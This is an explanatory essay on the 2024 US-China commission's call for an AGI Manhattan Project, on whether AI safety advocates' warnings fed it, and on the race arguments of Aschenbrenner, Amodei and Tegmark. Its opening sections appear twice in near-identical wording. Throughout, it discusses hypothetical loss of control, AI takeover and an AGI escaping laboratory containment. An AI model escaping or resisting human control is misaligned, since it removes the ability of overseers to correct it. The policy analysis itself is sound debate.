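# Did AI safety advocates' security arguments help produce the proposals for an AGI Manhattan Project?

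## What the 2024 commission proposed, and the question of blame

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission was calling for race policy, which is government action meant to reach advanced AI before a rival does, not just to slow the rival down.

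Safety advocates, people and organisations whose stated main purpose is to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, had warned about the same technology for years. Many of them fear loss of control above all, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop it. To make that case they had to argue that advanced AI would be extraordinarily powerful, and governments tend to want powerful technology. After the commission published its report, some safety advocates concluded that their own movement had helped bring about the proposal. Others answered that rivalry with China, defence interests and industry lobbying would have produced it anyway.

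### The commission and its powers

Congress created the commission in October 2000, in that year's defence authorization act, to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The founding law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, provides for twelve members with expertise in national security and US-China relations, each with one vote. The party leaders in the two chambers each choose three members, for renewable terms of about two years. According to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, for example, Chuck Schumer chose Michael Kuiken, and House Speaker Mike Johnson chose Leland Miller.

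The commission's members can hold hearings, take evidence under oath and obtain information from the Pentagon and the CIA. They cannot make rules, fund programs or oblige Congress to vote on anything. They mainly produce a yearly report with recommendations, which must cover eleven subjects ranging from weapons proliferation and energy to the safety of Chinese food imports. The list does not name AI, though it includes the related subjects of cyber capabilities and technology transfers. The commission's *About Us* page describes it as a body of the legislative branch, so the proposal did not come from the White House or the Pentagon, which would have had to run such a program.

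When the news broke, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how often Congress had adopted the commission's top recommendation in the past. No one in the thread gave a figure. A trade-law bulletin, *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, offers a rough answer. It says the commission is known for a hard line on China and its recommendations are "often not acted upon", although the incoming Trump administration seemed more likely than most to take up some of them. *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (Axios, 2025) calls the annual report a roadmap for Congress. Both descriptions can be true, because lawmakers can draw on the commission's proposals for years and still leave most of them unused.

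All twelve commissioners voted for the 2024 report, which gives the AGI proposal some bipartisan standing. But they voted on all 32 of its recommendations together, most of them about trade, investment and military matters, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly any one commissioner felt about AGI.

### What the recommendation contains

The *2024 Report to Congress* marks ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and lists the one on AGI first. It recommends that Congress "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It then defines AGI in one sentence and lists two specific actions.

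One of these is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Government agencies usually depend on yearly appropriations. Multiyear authority would let officials promise a company years of purchases, and a company needs something like that promise before it builds a very large data center for a single customer. The commissioners didn't name a sum or an agency. Kuiken, who by his own account proposed the idea, told Axios that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He compared it with both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program because industry did much of the work in each. On this account, the government would buy AGI from existing companies, perhaps without building its own laboratory like Los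 Alamos.

The other action is a "DX Rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the US government move its orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The great majority of Pentagon contracts carry the lower of the system's two ratings, DO, which takes priority over ordinary commercial orders. A DX order takes priority over both. According to the Defense Contract Management Agency's *Defense Priorities & Allocations System (DPAS)*, a firm that makes the item must accept a rated order if the buyer offers normal terms and the firm can meet the delivery date. It must also schedule production around that date and pass the rating down to suppliers at every level of the chain.

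If a factory had orders for the same advanced chips from a commercial cloud company, an ordinary Pentagon program and an AGI project with a DX rating, it would have to fill the AGI project's order first. If the factory were short of a component for those chips, the component's maker would have to put that order first too. All DX orders rank equally under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules, so if the AGI project and a nuclear missile program both needed the chips, the agencies placing the orders would have to agree on whose order came first.

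The Pentagon grants this status sparingly, and only the secretary of defense can approve it. In December 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) had sixteen programs on its DX list, including the Trident, Minuteman III and Sentinel nuclear missiles, the B-2 bomber, missile defence, and five programs for the president's aircraft and helicopters. Each entry is a single program. An "ecosystem" is much larger, and the commissioners did not say what it includes. It surely covers chips and servers, and it might also cover transformers, cooling equipment and power turbines.

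### An ambiguous target

The recommendation's definition of AGI contains two different thresholds. The commission wrote that AGI systems at least match people "across all cognitive domains", but also that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did legal, scientific and clerical work as well as a competent professional would meet the first threshold but not the second. The second is much closer to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best human experts at virtually everything. It is stricter in one respect, because "every task" allows no exceptions.

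Perhaps the drafters thought that AGI begins at parity with people and that general superiority soon follows. That is a respectable view among people who expect fast progress, but it is a contested forecast and doesn't belong in a definition. The difference between the two levels would matter to an official running the program, who would need to know which one counted as success and whether to keep spending after machines matched people. Loss of control is a worry at either level, but a system that outthinks every human overseer is much harder to correct than one that merely equals them.

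On the commission's web page of *Recommendations*, AGI "would usurp the sharpest human minds", but the printed report has "surpass". The Washington Times (2024) quoted the "usurp" version a week after the release. "Usurp" suggests the loss of control that safety advocates warn about, but the word is almost certainly a slip.

The recommendation does not address that possibility. It has no provisions for safety testing, human control of the finished system, protection against theft, or conditions under which work should stop. The other proposals in the same chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, don't cover these matters either. They concern biotechnology, humanoid robots, grid equipment, connected devices, Chinese investors on company boards and quantum technology. Elsewhere in the list, the commissioners did propose a review of safety testing by federal auditors, but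 it would cover consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese one. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". His answer addressed which country would have AGI rather than whether any country could control it. At a hearing on the report, he had also said, according to The Washington Times, that the United States would find itself at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first. The phrase is the reverse of "decisive strategic advantage", a familiar term in writing on AI risk for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The resemblance is part of what alarmed safety advocates, but it proves little on its own, because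 war planners have thought in such terms since long before AI.

### The reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum

Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. The news appeared on its forum under the title *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. A user called sapphire wrote that they had spent the day crying and that "we contributed to this." As evidence, sapphire said that many important people had read "Leopold's report", meaning *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead. Sapphire added that "the background work" was older than Aschenbrenner's involvement.

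Another commenter thought the recommendation was very bad but still rejected the confession, writing, "I don't feel that I contributed to this." The discussion turned to whether the movement had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on China the way he did. Someone replied that much of his influence and intellectual growth came from the movement and its ideas, and that he probably would not have written the essay if the wider community had not existed. The next commenter accepted all of this but saw no reason to blame everyone, arguing that nuclear weapons would not have existed without the physicists of the 1930s, yet it is unclear whether better ethical norms among them would have prevented the bomb.

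That exchange depends on Aschenbrenner's standing in the safety community. He is a safety-adjacent author, meaning one who came from, worked in or took funding from that community, whether or not it endorses what he writes. Under a post by Ben West, forum members argued at length over whether Aschenbrenner still counted as one of them. He had helped to run a large effective altruist fund and later started an investment firm, and one participant, reading phrases like "listen to us", wondered who "us" meant. Another pointed out that a commission guided by the movement's central position would have worried about misaligned AI and would not have recommended an arms race. If the commissioners listened to the movement at all, they took up only some of its arguments.

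A harsher critic in the first thread made an argument that did not depend on Aschenbrenner. The critic said the movement had always told people that superintelligent AI was "imminent and immensely powerful", so somebody would predictably ignore the warning and take the rest as a reason to build it first. Another commenter replied, "Should I lie to people?" and asked what would have gone better had safety advocates kept quiet. The same commenter noted that many of them had argued against publicising the power of AI.

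I think the critic found a weakness here, and a comment on a second forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes...*, shows why.

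## What the 2024 commission proposed, and the question of blame

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission was calling for race policy, which is government action meant to reach advanced AI before a rival does, rather than only to slow the rival.

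Safety advocates, the people and organisations whose stated main purpose is to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, had spent years warning about the same technology. Many of them most fear loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop it. To make that case, they had to argue that advanced AI would be extraordinarily powerful, and governments tend to want powerful technology. After the commission published its report, some safety advocates concluded that their movement had helped bring the proposal about. Others answered that rivalry with China, defence interests and industry lobbying would have produced it without them.

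### The commission and its powers

Congress created the commission in October 2000, in a defence authorization act, to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The founding law, codified as *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, provides for twelve members with expertise in national security and US-China relations, each with one vote. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and Senate each choose three members, for renewable terms of about two years. For example, Chuck Schumer chose Michael Kuiken and House Speaker Mike Johnson chose Leland Miller, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*.

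The members can hold hearings, take evidence under oath and obtain information from the Pentagon and the CIA, but they cannot make rules, fund programs or require Congress to vote. Their main product is a yearly report with recommendations, which must cover eleven subjects, from weapons proliferation and energy to the safety of Chinese food imports. The list includes cyber capabilities but does not name AI. The commission describes itself on its *About Us* page as a body of the legislative branch, so the proposal did not come from the executive branch, which would have to run the program.

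In the thread *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many safety advocates write, a reader asked how often Congress had adopted the commission's top recommendation in the past. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a trade bulletin, gives a rough answer. It says that the commission generally takes a hard line on China and that its recommendations are "often not acted upon", although the incoming Trump administration might advance some of them. *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an Axios article, called the annual report a roadmap for Congress. Both descriptions can be true, because lawmakers can draw on the report for years without acting on most of its proposals.

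All twelve commissioners voted for the 2024 report, which gives the AGI proposal some bipartisan standing. But they voted on the report as a whole, and most of its 32 recommendations concern trade, investment and security matters unrelated to AI, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly any one commissioner felt about AGI.

### What the recommendation contains

The *2024 Report to Congress* marks ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and puts the one on AGI first. It says Congress should "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It then defines AGI in one sentence and lists two specific actions.

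One of these is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Agencies usually depend on yearly appropriations. Multiyear authority would let officials promise a company years of purchases, which makes it easier to justify a very large data center for a single customer. The commissioners named no sum and no lead agency. Kuiken, who says he proposed the idea, told Axios that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He compared it with both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which he described as contracts with industry. On this account, the government would buy AGI from existing companies, perhaps without building its own laboratory like Los Alamos.

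The other action is a "DX Rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The term comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is authorized by the Defense Production Act of 1950 and lets the US government move its orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. The great majority of Pentagon contracts carry the lower of the system's two ratings, DO, which takes priority over ordinary commercial orders. A DX order takes priority over both. The Defense Contract Management Agency's *Defense Priorities & Allocations System (DPAS)* sets out a supplier's duties. A firm that makes the item must accept a rated order if the buyer offers normal terms and the firm can meet the date. It must then schedule production around that date and pass the rating down through every level of its supply chain.

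If a factory had orders for the same advanced chips from a commercial cloud company, an ordinary Pentagon program and the AGI project with a DX rating, and could not fill all three on time, it would have to fill the AGI project's order first. The makers of any component the factory needed would have to give that order the same preference. DX orders rank equally under Subpart 11.6 of the federal procurement rules, so if the AGI project and a nuclear missile program both needed the chips, the agencies placing the orders would have to settle between them whose order came first.

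The Pentagon grants this status sparingly, and only the secretary of defense can approve it. In December 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) had sixteen programs on its DX list, including the Trident, Minuteman III and Sentinel nuclear missiles, the B-2 bomber, missile defence, and five programs for the president's aircraft and helicopters. An "ecosystem" is much larger than any of these, and the commissioners did not say what it includes. It surely covers chips and servers, and it might also cover transformers, cooling equipment and power turbines.

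### An ambiguous target

The recommendation's definition of AGI contains two different thresholds. The commission wrote that AGI systems at least match people "across all cognitive domains", but also that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did legal, scientific and clerical work exactly as well as people do would meet only the first threshold. The second is much closer to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best human experts at virtually everything, and is stricter in one respect because "every task" allows no exceptions.

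Perhaps the drafters saw parity with people as the threshold and expected general superiority to follow soon after. That is a respectable view among people who expect fast progress, but it is a forecast and does not belong in a definition. The difference would matter in practice, because an official running the program would need to know when it had succeeded and whether to keep spending after machines matched people. Loss of control is a worry at either level, but a system that outthinks every human overseer is much harder to correct than one that only equals them.

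On the commission's web page of *Recommendations*, AGI "would usurp the sharpest human minds", where the printed report has "surpass". The Washington Times (2024) quoted the "usurp" version a week after the release. The word is almost certainly a slip, although it suggests the loss of control that safety advocates warn about.

The recommendation does not address that possibility. It has no provisions for safety testing, human control of the finished system, protection against theft, or conditions under which work should stop. The other proposals in the same chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, do not cover these subjects either. They concern biotechnology, humanoid robots, grid equipment, connected devices, Chinese investors on company boards and quantum technology. Elsewhere in the list, the commissioners wanted federal auditors to examine the safety testing of consumer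 products and medical devices imported from China.

When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese one. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". His answer addressed which country should have AGI, but the question was whether any country could control it. Earlier, at a hearing on the report, he had said that the United States would find itself at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China arrived first. This is the reverse of the "decisive strategic advantage" familiar from writing on AI risk, which means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The resemblance proves little on its own, because war planners thought in such terms long before AI.

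### The reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum

Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. On its forum, a user called sapphire wrote of having spent the day crying over the news and said "we contributed to this." As evidence, sapphire said that many important people had read "Leopold's report", meaning *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead. Sapphire added that "the background work" began before Aschenbrenner was involved.

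Another commenter thought the recommendation was very bad but rejected the confession, writing "I don't feel that I contributed to this," and asked whether the movement had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter the way he did. Someone replied that a good part of his influence and intellectual growth came from the movement and its ideas, and that he probably would not have written the essay if the wider community had not existed. The next commenter granted this but still saw no reason to blame everyone. This commenter argued that nuclear weapons would not have existed without the physicists of the 1930s, but that it is unclear whether better ethical norms among those physicists would have prevented the bomb.

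The question of blame depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's relationship to the safety community. He is a safety-adjacent author, meaning one who comes from, worked in or took funding from that community, whether or not it endorses what he writes. Under a post by Ben West, forum members argued at length over whether Aschenbrenner still counted as one of them. He had helped to run the Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, and later started an investment firm. One participant responded to phrases like "listen to us" by asking who "us" was. Another pointed out that if the commissioners had followed the movement's central position, they would have worried about misaligned AI and would not have recommended an arms race.

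A harsher critic in the original thread made the argument without relying on Aschenbrenner. This critic said the movement had always told people that superintelligent AI was "imminent and immensely powerful", so it was predictable that somebody would ignore the warning and treat the rest as a reason to build it first. Another commenter replied, "Should I lie to people?" and demanded to know how anything would have gone better had safety advocates kept quiet. The same commenter noted that many of them had argued against talking publicly about the power of AI.

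The critic had a point, and a comment under a second forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes...*, shows why. The commenter thought that, setting aside the risks of AI, the US government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognises that AGI is possible. Safety advocates warn that AGI would be both powerful and dangerous, but only the danger gives a government a reason to hold back, so an official who believes only the claim about power will want to race.

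Commenters in the thread also discussed US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and were greatly expanded from October 2022. Some safety advocates had supported these controls. One commenter thought they were enough by themselves to start an arms race. If so, the movement's responsibility would begin two years before the commission's report.

### Three claims inside "helped produce"

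The claim that safety advocates helped produce the proposal can mean that the proposal would not have existed without them, that they made it likelier, or that a race proposal was coming anyway and they supplied only its wording and target. The forum members switched between these meanings, though evidence for one is often no evidence for another. For instance, the remark that Aschenbrenner would not have written his essay without the movement is relevant to the origin of the proposal only if the commissioners needed the essay.

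The claim that the proposal would not have existed without safety advocates fails if even one other cause would have been enough to produce it, whatever the advocates had said. In the same chapter, the commissioners urged federal investment in quantum technology at every stage from basic research to the market, though no comparable movement had been warning that quantum computers might end humanity. So the commission could want a state-led push for a technology without such warnings. But it did not ask for a Manhattan Project for quantum computers, and that difference still needs an explanation.

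The claim that safety advocates made the proposal likelier is more modest and harder to refute. Suppose, for illustration, that such a proposal had a 60 per cent chance of appearing without them and a 75 per cent chance with them. They would then have raised its chances by a quarter. Yet in four out of five cases where it appeared, it would have appeared without them (assuming that their warnings never prevented a proposal that would otherwise have been made). Evidence for such a shift has to show who read what, who briefed whom, and whether anyone changed their mind as a result. David Mathers asked for "hard evidence" of that sort in West's thread. He had searched the commission's report for Aschenbrenner's name and not found it, though he conceded that this did not prove much.

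Safety advocates might have contributed to the proposals through security framing, which presents AI mainly as a matter of national security, whether as a danger to guard against or as a power to acquire. International relations scholars call it securitization when a speaker persuades an audience that something threatens survival and so justifies exceptional measures. Blaming the advocates' essays therefore requires evidence that they persuaded the commissioners, which they could not have done if the commissioners never read them or already believed their claims.

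One could test the claim about wording and target by comparing the commission's language with that of safety advocates, AI companies and earlier proposals for competing with China, looking for phrases or ideas that only one of these groups was using. Such borrowing would matter even if a race proposal was certain to come, because a crash program for military drones or chip factories differs greatly from one that aims at machines smarter than anyone alive. Kuiken told Axios that AGI was the target because it "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". By "everyone" he may have meant the AI companies, which had used the term in their publicity for years.

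## The essays that argued for an American lead in the name of safety

In 2024 two writers with backgrounds in AI safety argued that the United States and its allies needed a clear lead over China in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October, a month before the commission's report. Both took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Aschenbrenner, and Amodei in later essays, thought that a country in a close race would cut corners on safety, while one with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous point. Mateusz, who analysed the case for racing in 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, thought these two essays had done the most to spread it.

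### Aschenbrenner's background

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, alleging he had leaked company secrets. He disputes this, saying he leaked nothing significant. He dedicated the essay to Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Jan Leike. He also thanked Leike; Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the effective altruist grantmaker Open Philanthropy; and Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years.

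The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes his AGI-focused investment firm as his response to the firing. He launched it alongside the essay, so he stood to gain if other investors came to share his forecast. That is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but someone who sincerely believed it would have made the same bet.

### What he predicted

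The series runs to 165 pages, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), and starts by extrapolating the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought each was growing roughly threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Together, those rates multiply effective compute by ten each year and by 10,000 in four years, though his own total for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, at about 100,000. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits on what a model can do with its existing intelligence, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools.

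He compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high school student. He expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027, so he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by then.

He chose that job because his next premise, rapid self-improvement, depends on it. Once AI could do AI research, a company could run hundreds of millions of copies. Aschenbrenner thought they could make a decade of algorithmic progress (at least five orders of magnitude) in a year or less. He expected this "intelligence explosion" to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

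Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Forecasts have since moved towards Aschenbrenner's, and some now predict faster progress. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its estimates. All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a higher bar than doing a researcher's job, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, by which time, on Aschenbrenner's schedule, the intelligence explosion would hardly have begun.

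His military argument is harder to check. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of the series, he compared the advantage superintelligence would give to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which he put at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a few months might be enough. He doubted that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

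Mateusz accepts that some possible AI system would let a superpower dominate the world, but doubts that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the effort. He points out that America failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan although it was far stronger than its opponents. Those wars are relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument even though they were about governing a hostile country and the Gulf War comparison is about destroying an army. Aschenbrenner also wants the winner to stop every other country from building dangerous superintelligence, which means controlling what governments do for years afterwards. Mateusz warns that if the American lead were too small for that, the race could leave both sides worse off, in a standoff like the Cold War.

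Someone can doubt this premise and still take the dangers of AI seriously. As Mateusz notes, a system could be capable of wrecking civilization without giving any one country reliable power over the others.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese language models no better than those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China could catch up through construction and theft "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's chip gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

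Aschenbrenner thought security at American labs was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms, and perhaps even a finished model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. China could then start its own intelligence explosion without having invented anything. This did not show that China was already racing to AGI, but Aschenbrenner asked Americans to plan as though it would. Critics reply that such planning could help provoke a Chinese effort.

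### What he recommended

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years, mainly so that it could spend some of that time on safety. He argued that with a lead of only two months, Americans would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear that China would finish first. A two-year lead would let them delay for six months to get better evidence that their systems were safe, or move a large share of their computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He thought researchers did not yet know how to control superhuman AI but could work it out if they had time.

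The leader in AI can widen its lead by going faster, which leaves it less time to understand each new system, or by stopping its rival from stealing its work, which doesn't require speeding up. Aschenbrenner favoured both but gave the highest priority to tighter security at the labs. He also wanted AI companies to build their data centers in the United States instead of in dictatorships, and to work with the military and intelligence agencies.

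He dismissed the hope of a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that American and Soviet arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would gain little. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence were decisive, a country could get that lead by breaking a treaty. He proposed offering China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. China would give up its own project and accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference.

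This plan would require the American government to slow down just when victory seemed close, and China to accept defeat instead of attacking the data centers. Aschenbrenner himself thought the temptation to strike first would be "tremendous". Others who expect fast progress prefer to negotiate earlier. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* covered a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Aschenbrenner's case for a race therefore depends not only on short timelines but also on the premise that no one could police an agreement well enough.

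### The Project, as forecast and as advice

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI, such as systems that help novices make bioweapons, to convince officials one after another, much as experimental results had convinced physicists that an atomic bomb was possible. He thought people in Washington would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project". The government might work with the labs as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalise them, while the leading companies merged more or less voluntarily and Congress provided trillions of dollars.

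He called his main claim "descriptive", meaning that a government project was inevitable, not that it would be good. Yet he also described it as the only sane option. He argued that no private chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, that only the government could keep out Chinese spies, and that competing startups were unlikely to slow down together when safety required it. He added that if a government project was inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to prepare.

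A reader who accepted the prediction that a government project was inevitable therefore had a reason to campaign for it at once, so that it would start in good time. If the project was avoidable in 2024, that reason fails, and Aschenbrenner would have to rely on his arguments about command, security and safety.

The commission proposed its own Manhattan Project less than six months after Aschenbrenner's essay, well ahead of his schedule, but the proposal was only advice to Congress. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 2026 and judged that most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track. The larger political predictions had not come true: the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Dubach called this part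 of the verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In 2017, when Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI, he warned that competition between the United States and China over AI could lead to a safety catastrophe. By October 2024 he was running Anthropic and recommending what he called an "entente" strategy.

Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, in "powerful AI". Amodei uses that term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could run as millions of copies, forming a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes the essay's plan for the coalition to secure its supply chain, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries and build more powerful systems quickly. The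 coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer them a share in AI's benefits if they joined. As more countries did so, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were at the end of the Cold War.

That passage is mainly about which governments should hold power. The connection with safety is clearer in what he said and wrote later. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he published an essay arguing that chip controls could decide whether China had powerful AI at the same time as America and its allies. He thought a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI systems would help build better ones. In an interview that year with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China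 would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, but he also wanted protection from the dangers of America's own systems. He wanted to stay ahead of authoritarian countries because he didn't expect them to use powerful AI well, and because "if we're not ahead, there's this racing dynamic".

So he still worried about the pressures of a race, as he had in 2017, but he now saw a large enough lead as the way to relieve them. He told his interviewer that his approach might be futile.

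Amodei gave his fullest account of the safety margin in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that even if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a meaningful way to stop them. He proposed holding those countries back for a few years by denying them chips and the tools to make them. The democracies could then "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably.

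Amodei's plan differs from Aschenbrenner's in that much of the lead would come from slowing China. That is not race policy, although the aim of winning comfortably is. Amodei also left the building of AI to private companies under a common legal framework. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by June 2026, he asked for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for loss of control and three other dangers, and for the government to have the power to block the release of models that failed. The commission's proposal for a race included no such tests.

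Amodei still presented the military stakes as enormous. He wrote in the same essay that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wanted the coalition's members to share chips, deny them to outsiders and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Each member would keep its sovereignty, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

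A writer for the magazine Current Affairs attacked this as a "shockingly simplistic" picture of good democracies and bad autocracies, and feared what the American military would do with the technology. Amodei had partly anticipated the objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranked democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might use it to seize power. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda red lines, and admitted that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding. If they are, restating the red lines won't answer the critic's point, because the strategy relies on democracies staying democratic while they hold more power than any government has ever had.

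### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied to Amodei in October 2024. In *The Hopium Wars*, he agreed that AGI would be immensely powerful but denied that anyone was close to controlling it. He argued that if the West raced, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose if either finished, regardless of who was ahead.

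*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same objection. It argues that present techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, that solving this would normally take a lot of trial and error, and that superhuman AI leaves no room for error. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore partly about how long the problem would take to solve. His plan might work if researchers could solve it in the two years that a good lead might provide, but the lead would run out first if they needed decades.

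Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Governments would set binding safety standards, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and companies could not build or release AGI until they could show quantitatively that it was safe. He thought the United States and China would each adopt such rules without a treaty, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. They would then have a shared interest in imposing similar rules on everyone else.

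In the comments under the post, several readers objected that Tegmark had defined tool AI as controllable AI, which left open how anyone would tell whether a general-purpose assistant qualified. He answered that companies should bear the burden of proof, as aircraft and drug makers do. Another reader questioned his appeal to self-interest, arguing that leaders might accept some risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was domination by their rival, and that a government could enforce strict standards on commercial AI while secretly developing AGI for its military. This reader argued that Tegmark's plan would work only if each side trusted the other to apply its rules everywhere, or if both knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable.

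One commenter pointed out that a warning could backfire if a government believed it could safely contain AGI in a laboratory and wanted to study it there before deciding what to do. Telling such a government that AGI was more dangerous would make it spend more on racing, unless the warning also convinced it that the system would escape.

### How much danger a lead is worth

Another commenter argued that racing could be rational even for a government that saw a substantial risk of an AI takeover. The commenter said it depended on how likely a takeover was, how bad it would be for China to get controllable AGI first, and how likely China was to hold back if America did.

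Racing adds to the chance of losing control and reduces the chance that China is first. A simple way to compare the two effects is to multiply the reduction by how bad a Chinese lead would be relative to loss of control. On this test, racing makes sense only if the result is larger than the added chance of losing control.

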